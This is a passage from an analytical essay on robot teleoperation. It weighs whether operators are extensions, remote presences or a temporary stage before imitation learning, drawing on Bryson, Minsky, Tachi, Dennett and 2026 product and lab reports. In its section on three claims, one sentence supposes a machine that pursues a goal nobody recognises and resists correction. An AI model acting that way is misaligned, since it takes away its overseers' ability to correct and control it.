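Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes about the ethics of AI, goes further than Shneiderman. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people should build and sell robots as property and treat them that way in law. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and she thought servants were acceptable only if nobody was dehumanised. She feared that people who took robots for persons would give them time and money that other people needed, and would blame machines for human decisions.

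Bryson offered Clark and Chalmers's concept of the extended mind to readers who dislike the idea of servants. She argued that there is a case for calling a robot an extension of its owner if it has no goals except those it takes from the owner. Her test is where the goals came from, rather than the close, reliable interaction Clark and Chalmers looked for, so it can cover a robot that works alone all day.

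She accepted that an autonomous robot has its own motivations and ways of deciding, unlike an avatar, which does only what its operator makes it do. But people choose the robot's motivations and design how it decides. In her words, "All their goals are derived from us."

Bryson put the main duty on builders, who must not make robots that their owners would have obligations to. She wanted robots to have mass-produced bodies and continuous backups of their memory, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person from a fire instead of a robot. In a 2016 addition to *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), Bryson agreed that people should not own moral subjects (beings whose interests count morally) and concluded that people should not manufacture them.

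Gunkel uses the term "instrumental theory of technology" for the position that robots are only tools. Prescott (2017) rejects this position in *Robots are not just tools*. One objection to it is that some of the work people want robots to do may require human-level intelligence, and that owning a machine with such intelligence would be wrong. Bryson replies that intelligence, which she defines as connecting perception to action, does not make something a moral subject. Her reply answers the objection only if builders can produce human-level intelligence without also producing whatever does make something a moral subject.

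### Three claims

Arguments for the extension view often combine three claims. The historical claim is that people have always been needed to make machines useful. The conceptual claim is that a machine's purposes come from people. The normative claim is that people should build and treat machines as tools. Each claim could be true even if the other two were false.

The historical claim fails if machines have done serious work for long periods with nobody directing them, watching them or ready to help. Lifts come close, since most have carried passengers without an attendant for decades, although passengers still choose the floor and can press an alarm. A defender can claim instead that people have usually been needed in complex and changing surroundings. That is easier to defend, but it allows for exceptions and for their number to grow.

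The conceptual claim is harder to refute. If a robot learns a goal in training that its builders did not want, Bryson can still say that the builders chose how it would learn, since she counts goals that people determine indirectly. But then "derived from us" means little more than "caused by us". Parents also influence what their children want, yet people don't regard grown children as extensions of their parents.

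A stricter version of the claim would count a goal as human only if some person would recognise it as theirs and could change it. A machine that kept pursuing a goal nobody recognised, and resisted correction, would then be a counterexample. The question is already practical, because some software agents run for hours on a short instruction.

Evidence about the past cannot settle the normative claim. Bryson herself writes in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that the place of AI in society requires "normative, not descriptive reasoning". The claim would fail if treating machines as tools led to worse results, for example if crews worked more safely with machines designed as teammates. It would also fail for any machine that could suffer. Bryson advises against building such a machine, but that gives people little guidance if one already exists.

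Mindell's remark about the useless machine shows how easily the claim that a useful robot needs a human purpose can be confused with the claim that it needs a person while it works. The first may well be true, but it does not imply the second, because a robot can serve someone's purpose while everyone is asleep.

### Whether the view can fail

Mindell says that one can always find a "wrapper of human control" around an apparently autonomous system. He includes programmers in this wrapper, since a computer carries out their intentions later. He also mentions an early driverless car for which people had set 1,300 parameters by hand. In 2025 he recalled that one of these was how close the car could come to another. He counts the Marines waiting for supplies as part of the cargo helicopter's wrapper.

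Under that definition, no machine could count against the view, because every machine has a designer and almost every useful machine has somebody who wants what it does. Mindell used to joke that only a rock is truly autonomous. If that is so, we learn nothing about robots by finding that they are not autonomous.

A defender's best reply is to stop counting designers as operators, since a designer who has gone home has no part in running the machine. Designers still matter because, as Mindell points out, a programmed safety limit moves a judgement from the person on the spot to "a group of people sitting around the table six months before". Those people may be better rested and have more time to think, but they cannot see what is in front of the machine. The wrapper is useful for identifying such decisions and who made them, but it does not show that anyone is in control while the machine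 is working.

With designers excluded, a practical test is to take the operators away and see how long each machine keeps working. Goertz's arm stops at once. A Mars rover finishes its latest instructions and waits. A robotaxi carries on until it meets something it can't handle without advice. A lift keeps running until it breaks. The longer a machine can continue and the more it can do in that time, the weaker the claim that it is an extension of its operator. Extension is therefore a matter of degree, and a machine can become less of an extension as engineers improve it.

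### People as extensions of machines

Taking the operator away can also show that the machine depends on the person for a few abilities it lacks. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described this arrangement in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), long before robotaxis. He started from the phrase "mechanically extended man", which suited older systems in which the operator supplied the initiative and direction, and the machinery extended first the arm and then the eye. In some large computer systems, he wrote, the remaining people were "there more to help than to be helped", mainly doing jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. Licklider suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines" and regarded them as attempts at full automation that had fallen short.

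His description fits both remote assistance and the work of an employee who takes over a household robot to do a chore it has not learned.

Licklider preferred a partnership between person and computer, which he compared to the relationship between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. When he recorded his own working hours, he found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. A computer could do that work while the person set goals, asked questions and judged the results. People would still fill gaps and handle situations that are each very rare but together often too common to ignore. They would therefore do some of the same work as the person in a humanly extended machine, but would also decide the purpose of that work.

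Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually do most of the thinking. He thought the partnership between people and machines might last 10 years or 500.

He also saw why it is hard to say who extends whom. Any machine is meant to help somebody, he wrote, but that person may be outside the system, while the operator inside it is helping the machine. In a robotaxi service, the car extends what the passenger and the company can do, since the passenger chooses the destination and the company earns the fare. The employee who answers the car's request for advice chooses neither the trip nor when the request comes, and instead extends what the car can do.

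The extension view can therefore be right about the owner but wrong about the operator, and how wrong depends partly on what the operator can do. An operator who can only answer the question on the screen works as a component of the system, while one who can also stop the car, change its route or take it out of service still directs it, even if the car needs directing only once a day.

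## The view that the operator is present through the machine

On the presence view, a good enough robot puts its operator where the robot is. In 1980 two engineers, one in the United States and one in Japan, independently proposed machines meant to do this.

### Minsky's mechanical hands

In *Telepresence*, an essay for the magazine *Omni*, Minsky (1980), the founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, proposed a remotely operated machine that needed no intelligence of its own. The operator would wear a jacket lined with sensors and small motors. When the operator moved an arm or a finger, mechanical hands somewhere else would make the same movement, and the operator would see and feel what happened there. A friend, Patrick Gunkel, suggested the word "telepresence", which Minsky liked because it stressed feedback to the senses. Minsky wanted the hands to feel so natural that operators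 would not notice "any significant difference" from their own.

Minsky's main reason for wanting telepresence was safety. A reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had partly melted down in 1979, and anyone inspecting the damage would absorb a year's permitted radiation in minutes. He put the cost of repairs and lost energy at $1 billion and thought telepresence might have cut it to a few million. He also wanted miners to work from the surface, so that a collapse would destroy robots instead of killing people. Telepresence would also let a labourer in Botswana or India sell skills in Japan without leaving home.

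Minsky expected the project to take 10 to 20 years and cost about $1 billion. He blamed the lack of progress partly on shrinking research budgets and partly on engineers' skill at working around the problem. For example, if a mechanical hand lacks the joint needed to connect two pipes, redesigning the fittings costs less than redesigning the hand. The hands therefore stay too clumsy for some unplanned tasks, such as turning a valve after an accident.

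Minsky admired a helmet that the engineer Steve Moulton had linked to a television camera on a roof in Philadelphia. The camera turned with the wearer's head, and the wearer felt as if they were standing on the roof. When Moulton made the camera turn twice as far as the head, wearers felt as if they had rubber necks. If Minsky's account is right, people can feel present through a body that does not move exactly as theirs does.

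### Tachi's telexistence

Susumu Tachi, an engineer who later taught at the University of Tokyo, called his version "telexistence". *Forty Years of Telexistence* (Tachi, 2019) dates the idea to a walk down a laboratory corridor on 19 September 1980. He realised that people construct a three-dimensional world from two flat images, one on each retina, by actively noticing how the images change. A robot would therefore only need to show the operator what their own eyes would have seen from its position. *The Japanese Professor Who's Spent Three Decades Perfecting a Human Avatar* (Jozuka, 2015) reports that when Tachi looked into his first prototype in 1981, he saw himself from behind, looking into the prototype.

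Tachi also wanted to solve two problems with powered suits such as Hardiman, which General Electric proposed in the 1960s to multiply its wearer's strength by 25. A malfunction could have injured the wearer, and the suit could do little without one. With telexistence, the operator feels as if they are inside the robot but sits somewhere safe, and the robot can also work by itself.

Tachi planned to use such robots in nuclear plants, under water and in disaster areas. Several would work at once under supervisory control, reporting their progress to a computer that passed selected information to one operator. When a robot could not do a task, the operator would take over its body. The Japanese government began an eight-year project based on this principle in 1983.

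Tachi's later robots conveyed more about the operator and the remote place. One from 2005 showed people nearby a live image of its operator. Another, which he demonstrated in 2012, transmitted texture and temperature to the operator's fingertips and helped persuade the XPRIZE Foundation to hold its Avatar contest.

Tachi hoped telexistence would let older people work through stronger bodies and let workers in other time zones replace the night shift. He also thought it would avoid the problems of labour migration, because foreign workers could do their jobs without moving. But those workers would be present only for their employers' purposes, and could not use the job to settle in the country as a migrant might.

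### Inhabiters, surrogates and the people they meet

A surrogate that works among people also has to make sense to them. A group at the University of Central Florida that included Greg Welch and Charles Hughes designed surrogates for teaching, training and medicine, and called the person in control the "inhabiter". *Continuum of Virtual-Human Space*, by Nagendran, Pillat and colleagues, places surrogates on three scales, each running from artificial to real. A surrogate is "real" in shape if it has a physical body and "real" in intelligence if a person controls it.

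| Surrogate | Appearance | Shape | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-game footballer modelled on a real player, with the computer playing | Real | Artificial | Artificial |
| Humanoid robot that looks human and works by itself | Real | Real | Artificial |
| Ordinary teleoperated robot | Artificial | Real | Real |
| Teleoperated robot with its operator's face projected onto it | Real | Real | Real |

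Because the scales are independent, a surrogate's face does not reliably show who controls it. The group used this deliberately in a system that trains teachers on a class of virtual pupils. An inhabiter can take over a pupil and answer the teacher, and is then present in the conversation. The pupil's invented appearance hides who the inhabiter is, so the inhabiter's identity does not influence how the teacher behaves.

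### Two robots and one puzzle

In most remote operation, only one person acts through a machine. In *Symmetric telepresence using robotic humanoid surrogates* (2015), Nagendran, Steed and colleagues gave each of two people a surrogate in the other's laboratory. They placed identical humanoids in Britain and the United States and recruited seven pairs of participants, with one member of each pair in each country. The pairs had to agree on the best next move in 20 unfinished games of noughts and crosses. Each participant stood at a board beside a robot that pointed for their partner, and heard the partner's voice through loudspeakers, with no video link.

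The researchers gave each participant a motion-tracked controller and told them it would help the robot in the room understand their pointing. They did not mention that it also moved the robot in the other country. The distant robot began to move up to about a second after a gesture.

The pairs could show each other squares without describing them. But the system tracked only pointing, so it did not convey their smiles, nods, shrugs and goodbye waves. When asked, seven participants said their partner had seemed to some extent to be in the laboratory, five said their partner had not, and two could not say. One felt that his partner was "standing right next to me", but only when he was not looking at the robot.

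The experiment showed that two people could gesture to each other through robots across the Atlantic. No pairs used a telephone or a video call for comparison, so the experiment could not show that the robots were better than either. One pair thought talking had been enough, although the recordings showed that they had also gestured.

The study also did not test whether the operators felt present at the other end, since they could not see the other room and did not know that they were moving a robot there. They could still point things out to someone on another continent, so a person can act through a surrogate without telepresence.

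### Hands for people who cannot use their own

The best practical evidence comes from people with little or no use of their arms. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2018) describes how such people operated a PR2, a human-sized wheeled robot with two arms.

Operators watched the view from a camera on the robot's head in an ordinary web browser. They steered with whatever they already used to control a computer, such as an eye tracker, a head tracker or their voice. They moved the robot's hand by clicking on a ring drawn around it on the screen. Each click moved the hand between 1.5 and 25 centimetres, and a yellow outline showed beforehand where the hand would go. The computer calculated the joint movements and the strength of the grip, but the operator chose every step.

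In the first study, 15 people across the United States operated a robot in Atlanta after an average of 72 minutes' training and practice. They took the Action Research Arm Test, in which patients grasp, lift and place objects for a score of up to 57. Their median score was 3 with their own arms and 17 with the robot. The researchers expected a maximum of 22 with the robot because its gripper had two fingers. The improvement exceeded 12 points, the stricter of two published estimates of the smallest change that matters to patients.

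The robot was slow. Participants took about four and a half minutes per completed item, compared with roughly five seconds for an able-bodied person, and the researchers had extended the time limit from one minute to eight. In another test, 12 of the 15 participants managed to fetch a bottle and bring its straw to a mannequin's mouth, taking between 8 and 77 minutes. Participants rated the robot useful and easy to use, but on average did not prefer it to a human caregiver.

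In the second study, Henry Evans used a PR2 at home for seven days in 2016. A stroke in 2002 had left him unable to speak and barely able to move. He had helped design the controls, so he was far from a typical user. In 22 and a half hours of operation, he completed 59 tasks. He fed himself yogurt at about one bite every five minutes and shaved his cheeks and jaw. His most successful idea, which the designers had not thought of, was to have the robot hold out a hairbrush to scratch his head on and a towel for his mouth. This kept him comfortable in bed for about two and a half hours in one session.

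He still needed somebody to put the spoon and yogurt within the robot's reach. Two researchers also lived in the house, watched every session and dealt with the robot's power cable.

The study is strong evidence that surrogates can give people back some control over their daily lives, but weaker evidence for the presence view. Evans mostly used the robot on his own body, so he was already where it was and could see it directly 80 per cent of the time. A defender of the extension view could describe his robot as a tool, like his wheelchair. The participants who operated the robot from other states are a better test, but Grice and Kemp measured what these participants could do, not whether they felt they were in Atlanta. Psychologists study that kind of feeling separately, in experiments on whether people experience an artificial body as their own.

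### Dennett's brain in Houston

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978), the narrator, also called Dennett, operates his own body by remote control. The Pentagon asks him to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead's radiation damages only the brain, so surgeons remove his, keep it alive in a vat in Houston and replace each nerve connection to his body with a radio link.

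After the operation the narrator walks up to the vat and looks at his own brain. He believes his thoughts happen inside it, but he can't make himself think "here I am, in the vat". He considers three answers to the question of where he is.

- He is where his body is. But if two men swapped brains, each would say that he had moved to the other's body, so a person seems to go where his brain goes.
- He is where his brain is. But suppose his body robbed a bank in California and Texas locked up the brain as punishment. His body could take a boat to Rio, and he would consider himself free.
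- He is where his point of view is. But then he could hardly ever be wrong about where he is, and a cinema audience can feel for a moment that it is on a roller coaster.

The narrator compares himself with workers who handle dangerous materials through mechanical arms, as Goertz's operators did. They can shift their point of view into the sealed chamber and back at will, but he thinks it would be "extravagant" to say they travel there. He later decides that he is in two places at once, like someone with a foot on each side of a state border, though this seems to matter less as it comes to seem more obviously true to him.

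The links fail one by one while he is underground, and he loses his hearing, his voice, the use of his right hand and then his sight. When the last link breaks, he finds that he is no longer buried alive in Oklahoma but is in Houston without a body.

The story separates where a person thinks, where they act and where they perceive from, which normally go together. It gives good reason to think that someone can act in a place without having a brain there. But a robot's operator, unlike the narrator, has a second body, the one at the desk, and this changes the result of the bank robbery test. If a robot robbed a bank, locking it up would leave its operator free, so the body at the desk would have to be locked up instead. For purposes of punishment, then, the operator is at the desk. When the link to a robot breaks, the operator just loses contact with it.

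### Dreyfus's objection

When Ken Goldberg's team was testing its web-controlled robot in 1994, a stranger emailed, "I don't believe that this is real." Goldberg agreed in *The Robot in the Garden* (2000) that the robot would have been easy to fake. The book includes a chapter by the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called *Telepistemology*, Goldberg's word for the study of what people can know from a distance.

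Dreyfus thought that remote experience could feel unreal even when the robot exists. In a passage quoted in *Interaction with the Virtual*, he says that people in the real world "must constantly be ready for dangerous surprises", and suggests that without this sense of vulnerability the whole experience may seem unreal. He also draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that anyone with a body needs an "optimal grip" on the world. For example, a person picking something up tends to grasp it in the way that gives the best grip. On this argument, an operator who cannot be hurt, and cannot shift position to get a better hold, is not fully present.

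Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replies that actions over the internet can carry real risk, and that computer networks are in an important sense an extension of the body. Evans took a physical risk when he shaved, and he irritated his skin, but he was in the room with the razor. Remote operators can have reasons to be alert even when a mistake would not hurt them. Grice and Kemp found that people worked carefully partly because a knocked-over object was often hard to pick up again.

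A harsher version of the objection is that distance leaves drone crews psychologically detached from the people they kill. Laurie Calhoun assumes this, according to a passage quoted in *Speed and Spatiality*. But what crews see can affect them, so physical safety does not guarantee detachment.

Dreyfus's point about vulnerability is stronger when a surrogate meets other people. In the transatlantic experiment, the robots sometimes came too close to participants, who stepped back. The operators could not see this happen and were in no danger. Better cameras would let operators keep the robots farther away, but only the people near the robots would still risk being hit.

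Engineers can do more about grip than about risk. Grice and Kemp's operators had trouble judging depth, so the screen could briefly show a simulated view from the height of the robot's hand. That is a poor substitute for leaning over to look. Tachi's cameras come closer because they follow the operator's head. Tachi and Dreyfus agree that people perceive by moving. The part of the objection about grip should weaken as robots improve, but the part about risk will remain.

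### When software fills in the movement

The Central Florida group at first used motion capture to copy the inhabiter's movements directly, which sent about 40 kilobits a second and was prone to noise. The group then gave each virtual character a library of "microposes", such as slouching or raising a hand. The inhabiter's gesture selects the nearest poses, the network carries about 10 bytes to identify them, and software at the other end blends them into a smooth movement. The inhabiter can also press a button to make the character smile or wink.

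When no inhabiter is in control, software makes the virtual pupils follow the teacher with their eyes, look bored and talk to each other. In their paper on the transatlantic experiment, Nagendran and colleagues prefer the word "surrogate" because it covers a figure controlled sometimes by a person and sometimes by a program. The word is convenient for designers, but people talking to a surrogate may want to know when its operator is present.

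A defender of the presence view can reply that human bodies also fill in details. Nobody chooses each muscle movement in a wave, so software that smooths a robot's wave does not make its operator absent. This reply works less well when software makes the choice, because an operator is more clearly present in an act that they chose and could have stopped. If a program triggers a robot's smile at a patient, the patient may credit the operator with a kindness the operator never felt.

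By that standard, an operator in Tachi's system is present only some of the time, because the robots work alone until one needs help. Telexistence Inc., the company he chairs, advertises a mix of human and artificial intelligence for reaching and grasping. Grice and Kemp suggest automating common tasks and leaving unusual ones to the operator. Minsky expected operators to become supervisors as robots took over their tasks, and thought computers would inevitably come to control the mechanical hands.

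In the part of Dennett's story reprinted by Clinton St. Quarterly (1985), technicians build a computer copy of the narrator's brain, called Hubert, and send it the same signals from his body. For weeks its responses match the brain's exactly, so they let it control a replacement body. The narrator can switch control between the brain and the copy, and at first he notices no difference. At the end, which the blog post *The Mind's I* quotes, he flips the switch and hears an outburst of relief from the one that had been without control. The brain and the copy had stopped matching, and for two horrible weeks that one had sensed everything the body did but could not affect it. An operator wearing a headset while the robot does all the work is in a milder version of the same position, because they may feel completely present even though they are not the one acting.

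## The view that the operator is a temporary stage

When an operator in a headset steers a humanoid robot through a chore, the company that built the robot often records the session, which it can use to train software. People who see the operator as a temporary stage believe that enough of these recordings will make the operator unnecessary.

Some companies sell their robots on the premise that the operator is a temporary stage. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, announced a wheeled factory robot called AIR that starts every job under an operator's control, so that it does useful work from its first shift. The company records each run and trains its software on the recordings until AIR can do the job alone, "typically within a month". The operator then stays available for situations that are new to the robot.

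Operators of such robots teach them through demonstrations and take over when they get stuck. A company might stop needing demonstrations but still need someone to take over, so operators will become unnecessary only if both kinds of work end.

### How a robot learns from its operator

The usual method is imitation learning. To teach a robot to pour coffee, for example, an operator steers its arms through the job. Many times a second, a computer saves an observation, such as the camera images and joint positions, together with the action the operator chose at that moment. The operator repeats the job hundreds of times, with the mug in different places.

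Engineers then train a policy, a program that takes in an observation and puts out an action. The policy predicts an action for each recorded observation, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to minimize the average difference between its predictions and what the operator did.

Errors can compound when the robot works alone, because each action changes the next observation. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of where any operator held it, the next image differs slightly from the recorded ones. The policy's next prediction is then likely to be worse, which can move the gripper further away. The robot can soon reach a situation that no demonstration covered, such as holding the coffee pot by its lid.

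Even rare errors add up over a long job. Suppose a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish nine times out of ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation treats every mistake as fatal and every step as independent, but neither is true of real jobs. If the robot could correct half of its mistakes, it would finish about 61% of the time instead of 37%.

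Engineers teach a robot to recover from mistakes by letting the policy run while an operator watches. When the robot goes wrong, the operator takes over and steers it back. The engineers add the correction to the data, train the policy again and repeat. The best-known procedure of this kind is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The new data cover situations that the policy gets the robot into and that the first demonstrations missed. A robot company therefore has a reason to have operators oversee robots in customers' homes, because their corrections become training data.

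Companies that collect demonstrations in advance may leave such lessons out. The Los Angeles Times interviewed Fernando Flores, who steers robot arms for Encord, a San Francisco company that sells training data. When he spills coffee, he deletes the recording of that attempt. The remaining recordings show how to pour, but not what to do after a spill. Encord's head of robotics learning expects its operators' data to help robots correct their own mistakes, but that would probably require recordings of recoveries too.

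### Learning without demonstrations

Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of training data, so robot companies also look for cheaper sources. Factory workers at the carmaker Rivian wear cameras that record their movements for robots made by Mind Robotics, according to Big Technology's *Rivian CEO*. Nobody has to steer a robot to produce these recordings, but video does not capture the exact force and grip that a robot's hand needs.

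1X (2026), which makes the household humanoid Neo, has tried to train the robot mostly on video. Its system has two parts. The first takes a picture of the scene and a written instruction, and generates a short video of Neo doing the task. 1X trained this part on video from the internet, 900 hours of first-person video of people, and 70 hours of robot data. The second part, trained on 400 hours of robot data, works out which movements would take Neo from each frame to the next.

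The company says this lets Neo attempt tasks for which it has no teleoperated demonstrations. Neo pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts using the first video generated, and in 45% using the best of eight. It had trouble pouring cereal and drawing. The system also needed about 12 seconds of computing for each 5 seconds of movement, which is too slow for tasks that require quick reactions.

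If this approach improves, companies will need fewer operators to teach the robot, but just as many to stand in for it until it succeeds much more often.

### What Neo does alone

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in their launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, that Neo would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. For other chores, owners could book a session with a remote operator, whom the company calls a "1X Expert". BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that Neo probably can't complete a task lasting more than 30 seconds by itself. According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X has blocked cooking altogether for the first owners.

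When Neo launched in October 2025, The Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot at 1X's headquarters. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, Neo did not complete a single task by itself, and an operator controlled everything it did. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, said that Neo would do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first.

Customers have had little chance to check. 1X announced in *NEO Factory* (April 2026) that full-scale production had begun in Hayward, California, but that the first robots were going to its own staff for testing at home. Some customers would get theirs in 2026 and others later. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (July 2026), Mielnik still expected Neo to reach American homes only at the end of the year, with operators steering it at first.

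Tesla is no further ahead with its humanoid, Optimus. In late October, Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said customer shipments could be ready by next year.

Better software removes the need for an operator only when the operator's purpose is to get a job done, so the temporary-stage view does not fit every use of Neo. Owners can steer the robot themselves from anywhere in the world, using a phone app and a headset. An owner who is travelling may still want to check the house or greet a visitor themselves through the robot, even after Neo has learned every chore.

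### Success rates in the laboratory

Research papers from 2026 are a better guide than product launches to what learned policies can do. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested the policy VLAct on real robots, with ten attempts per task. VLAct completed 92.5% of its attempts at short, familiar tasks with one arm. On longer tasks in unfamiliar conditions, including some with kinds of objects it had not trained on, it scored 82.5%, against 47.5% for a comparison policy. These longer tests gave credit for each completed step, so the robot did not necessarily finish 82.5% of the tasks.

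*From Foundation to Application* (2026) shows how far those two measures can differ. It tested robots running a policy called LingBot-VLA-2.0 on two tasks under familiar conditions. In sorting a refrigerator, the robots earned 77.1% of the available credit for progress but finished the job in only 60% of attempts. In cleaning a stove, they earned 84.3% of the credit and finished 66.7% of the time. As the calculation for 100 steps suggests, a robot that gets most steps right can still leave many jobs unfinished.

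Success also varies greatly from one household task to the next, so an average can hide the failures that matter most to a homeowner, such as leaving the stove on. *SLA* (2026) tested a policy in a simulated kitchen, with 150 attempts per task. The policy closed a drawer in 97.3% of attempts but moved an object from a cabinet to the counter in only 21.3%. It turned on the microwave in 93.3% of attempts and turned off the stove in 22.7%.

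New tasks are harder still. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 24% for a policy called π0.5 on benchmark tasks it had not trained on. On real robots, *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) found that ACT, one of the seven models tested, succeeded in 18% of attempts at familiar tasks and 8% of attempts at tasks outside its training conditions.

These figures come from laboratories and simulations, and none measures how often robots complete chores in homes they had never entered. Homes are less tidy than test benches, and the Los Angeles Times reports that many humanoids still struggle to open doors, fridges and washing machines smoothly. They have trouble working out where to grasp a handle and how hard to pull it.

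Factories are easier to automate than homes because the job and its surroundings change less. In a press release, the company Embodied AI claims 98% reliability for a two-armed machine that handles cables for an electronics manufacturer, which had asked for 90%. The figure is the company's own, but it is plausible for one task in one place. Operators may therefore prove temporary in many factories long before they do in homes.

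### Robot pilots

People who steer robots for a living are often called pilots. Flores, a senior robotic pilot, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. After each successful pour, he empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again. "The repetitiveness, it can cause some discomfort," he told the Los Angeles Times. Colleagues sort silverware and open and close refrigerator doors in Encord's replica of an American home in Hayward. Another pilot plugs cables into penny-sized sockets all day to prepare robots for work in data centres.

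Flores said the work takes critical thinking. He moves the mug and changes what is on the counter so that the recordings cover more situations, and the quality of the policy depends partly on how well he chooses those situations.

The newspaper described how companies look for cheaper pilots, though it did not report what pilots earn. Tutor Intelligence has 100 robots near Boston that learn factory work from operators, ten of them in Boston and the rest in Mexico and the Philippines. Gatsby, a cleaning service in San Francisco, has had an operator in Mexico clean an American home using a humanoid robot. Minsky hoped in 1980 that workers would one day sell their skills abroad without leaving home, and Gatsby's operator did so. One of Gatsby's founders admitted that precise hand movements are still very hard.

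China has more than 40 state-owned centres for collecting robot data, where hundreds of people demonstrate movements. Buyers worldwide bought about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, many of them to collect training data, according to International Federation of Robotics figures that Inc. Russia cites.

Encord also plans to employ hundreds of operators to step in when its clients' robots fail. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects robots to need this help even as they master more sophisticated tasks. Once Encord knows where robots usually go wrong, he said, it can move the work to the American Midwest or to cheaper places abroad. The job could then be temporary for the pilots in Hayward, with other people continuing it elsewhere.

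### Strangers in the house

1X has tried to limit what its operators can see in customers' homes, and when. The operators work in the United States and can connect only when the owner has scheduled a session and granted them access. The rings around Neo's ears change colour while an operator is connected. The company promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter.

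SMARTmania points out that these protections have limits. Blurring faces does not hide letters on the table, and a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it, so the owner has to choose between keeping the room private and having it cleaned by the robot.

Defenders compare letting a remote expert operate a robot in the home with letting in a cleaner or a plumber, as BGR notes. The comparison is fair for a single scheduled visit, and a remote expert cannot take anything from the house. But the robot can film the whole house for the expert's employer, which a plumber does not usually do, and a hacker could use it to look around at night. The person who accepts the terms may also live with others who have not agreed to them.

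Homes would still lack privacy if nobody steered the machines live, because software that learns from homes needs recordings of them. In 2020 development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, which nobody was steering, photographed the homes of people who had agreed to test them. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures to train software, and some shared pictures, including one of a woman on the toilet, in private groups on social media. iRobot and the labelling company said that sharing them broke their contracts.

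Owners of a Neo can refuse to let 1X use their data for improvement, and the company says the robot works even if they do. Børnich nevertheless speaks of a kind of social contract in which the first customers supply data from their homes so that the robot can get better. If many refuse, the robots will have fewer real homes to learn from. Making operators unnecessary for later customers therefore depends partly on early customers giving up some privacy.

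### Hidden operators

1X tells customers when a person is steering its robot, but audiences at other demonstrations have had to guess. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely controlled some of what the Optimus robots did as they poured drinks and chatted with guests. Musk did not mention the remote control on stage. At another Tesla demonstration, in December 2025, a robot collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected, according to SlashGear.

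A researcher who spent a year in a robotics laboratory describes similar scenes in Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*. At a conference, a speaker asked his humanoid for a hug and it hugged him. An operator wearing a headset controlled its every movement, out of the audience's sight. At a robot race, two engineers steered a humanoid and two more held a frame to catch it if it fell. The camera operator filmed only the robot.

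The essay concludes that the autonomy reported in headlines is a performance sustained by hidden workers. The scenes show that people staged some demonstrations, but not that every machine has a person behind it. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, cleans the floor with nobody steering it. The essay is more persuasive about who loses when operators are hidden. The operators get no credit for skilled work, and funders may put money into machines because they overestimate what the machines can do alone.

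In February 2026 several outlets reported that an MIT study had exposed this practice. DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Robotları Kontrol Eden İnsan Operatörler Gizleniyor!* said a comprehensive MIT report showed that hidden operators were common across the industry. The original was an article published in MIT Technology Review on 23 February. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) names the magazine in its text but calls the article an academic report in its headline. MIT owns the magazine, but its articles are journalism, not university research. DonanımHaber gives no count of demonstrations with and without hidden operators, which would be needed to show how common they are.

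Hidden remote control also makes the temporary-stage view harder to judge. If a company films a robot folding a shirt under remote control one year and by itself the next, the company has made real progress, but the two videos may look the same.

### Shrinking or moving

The number of operators a company employs is a poor measure of how much each robot needs them. Suppose 10,000 robots each need an hour of steering a day. If the company improves them until each needs six minutes, then sells ten times as many, it still needs the same number of operator hours. 1X plans to expand its capacity by about that much, from 10,000 robots a year to more than 100,000 by the end of 2027.

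Operator time per robot is a better measure, but it can also mislead. Owners whose robot has learned to fold towels may start asking it to pack suitcases, so operator time might stay the same even though the software has improved. To separate the two effects, a company would have to publish the operator time for a fixed list of chores alongside the total. If the fixed-list time fell but the total did not, the operators' work would have moved to harder tasks. The need for operators would be shrinking only if both fell.

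Another test of the view is whether later robots need less help from their first day in a new home, as they should if they start with what earlier ones learned. Suppose each new robot needs a lot of help in its first month and little afterwards. If robots delivered two years later still needed as much help in their first month, the company would have to keep operators for as long as it kept finding customers. Embodied AI could run the same test by checking whether its typical month of training gets shorter with each new factory.

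1X's launch announcement and factory update include none of these figures. Even the companies that expect the most from learning still include operators in their plans. Embodied AI keeps one on hand for unfamiliar situations, and Encord is preparing to hire hundreds. These plans are stronger evidence that operators' share of the work will shrink than that operators will disappear.

A company could also save on wages by removing the operators from its household robots before the software was reliable. A robot that failed while loading the dishwasher could stop and leave the job to its owner, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it gets stuck under a sofa. A fall in operator hours therefore supports the temporary-stage view only if the robots still get the chores done.

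## What distance does to control: delay, touch and sight

An operator who cannot control a distant machine is hardly acting through it, so the dispute between the three views starts with how much control an operator keeps at a distance. Delay, poor touch feedback, a poor view and broken links all reduce that control. Engineers have remedies for each of these problems, but most remedies leave some of the operator's decisions to the machine.

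### Moving and waiting

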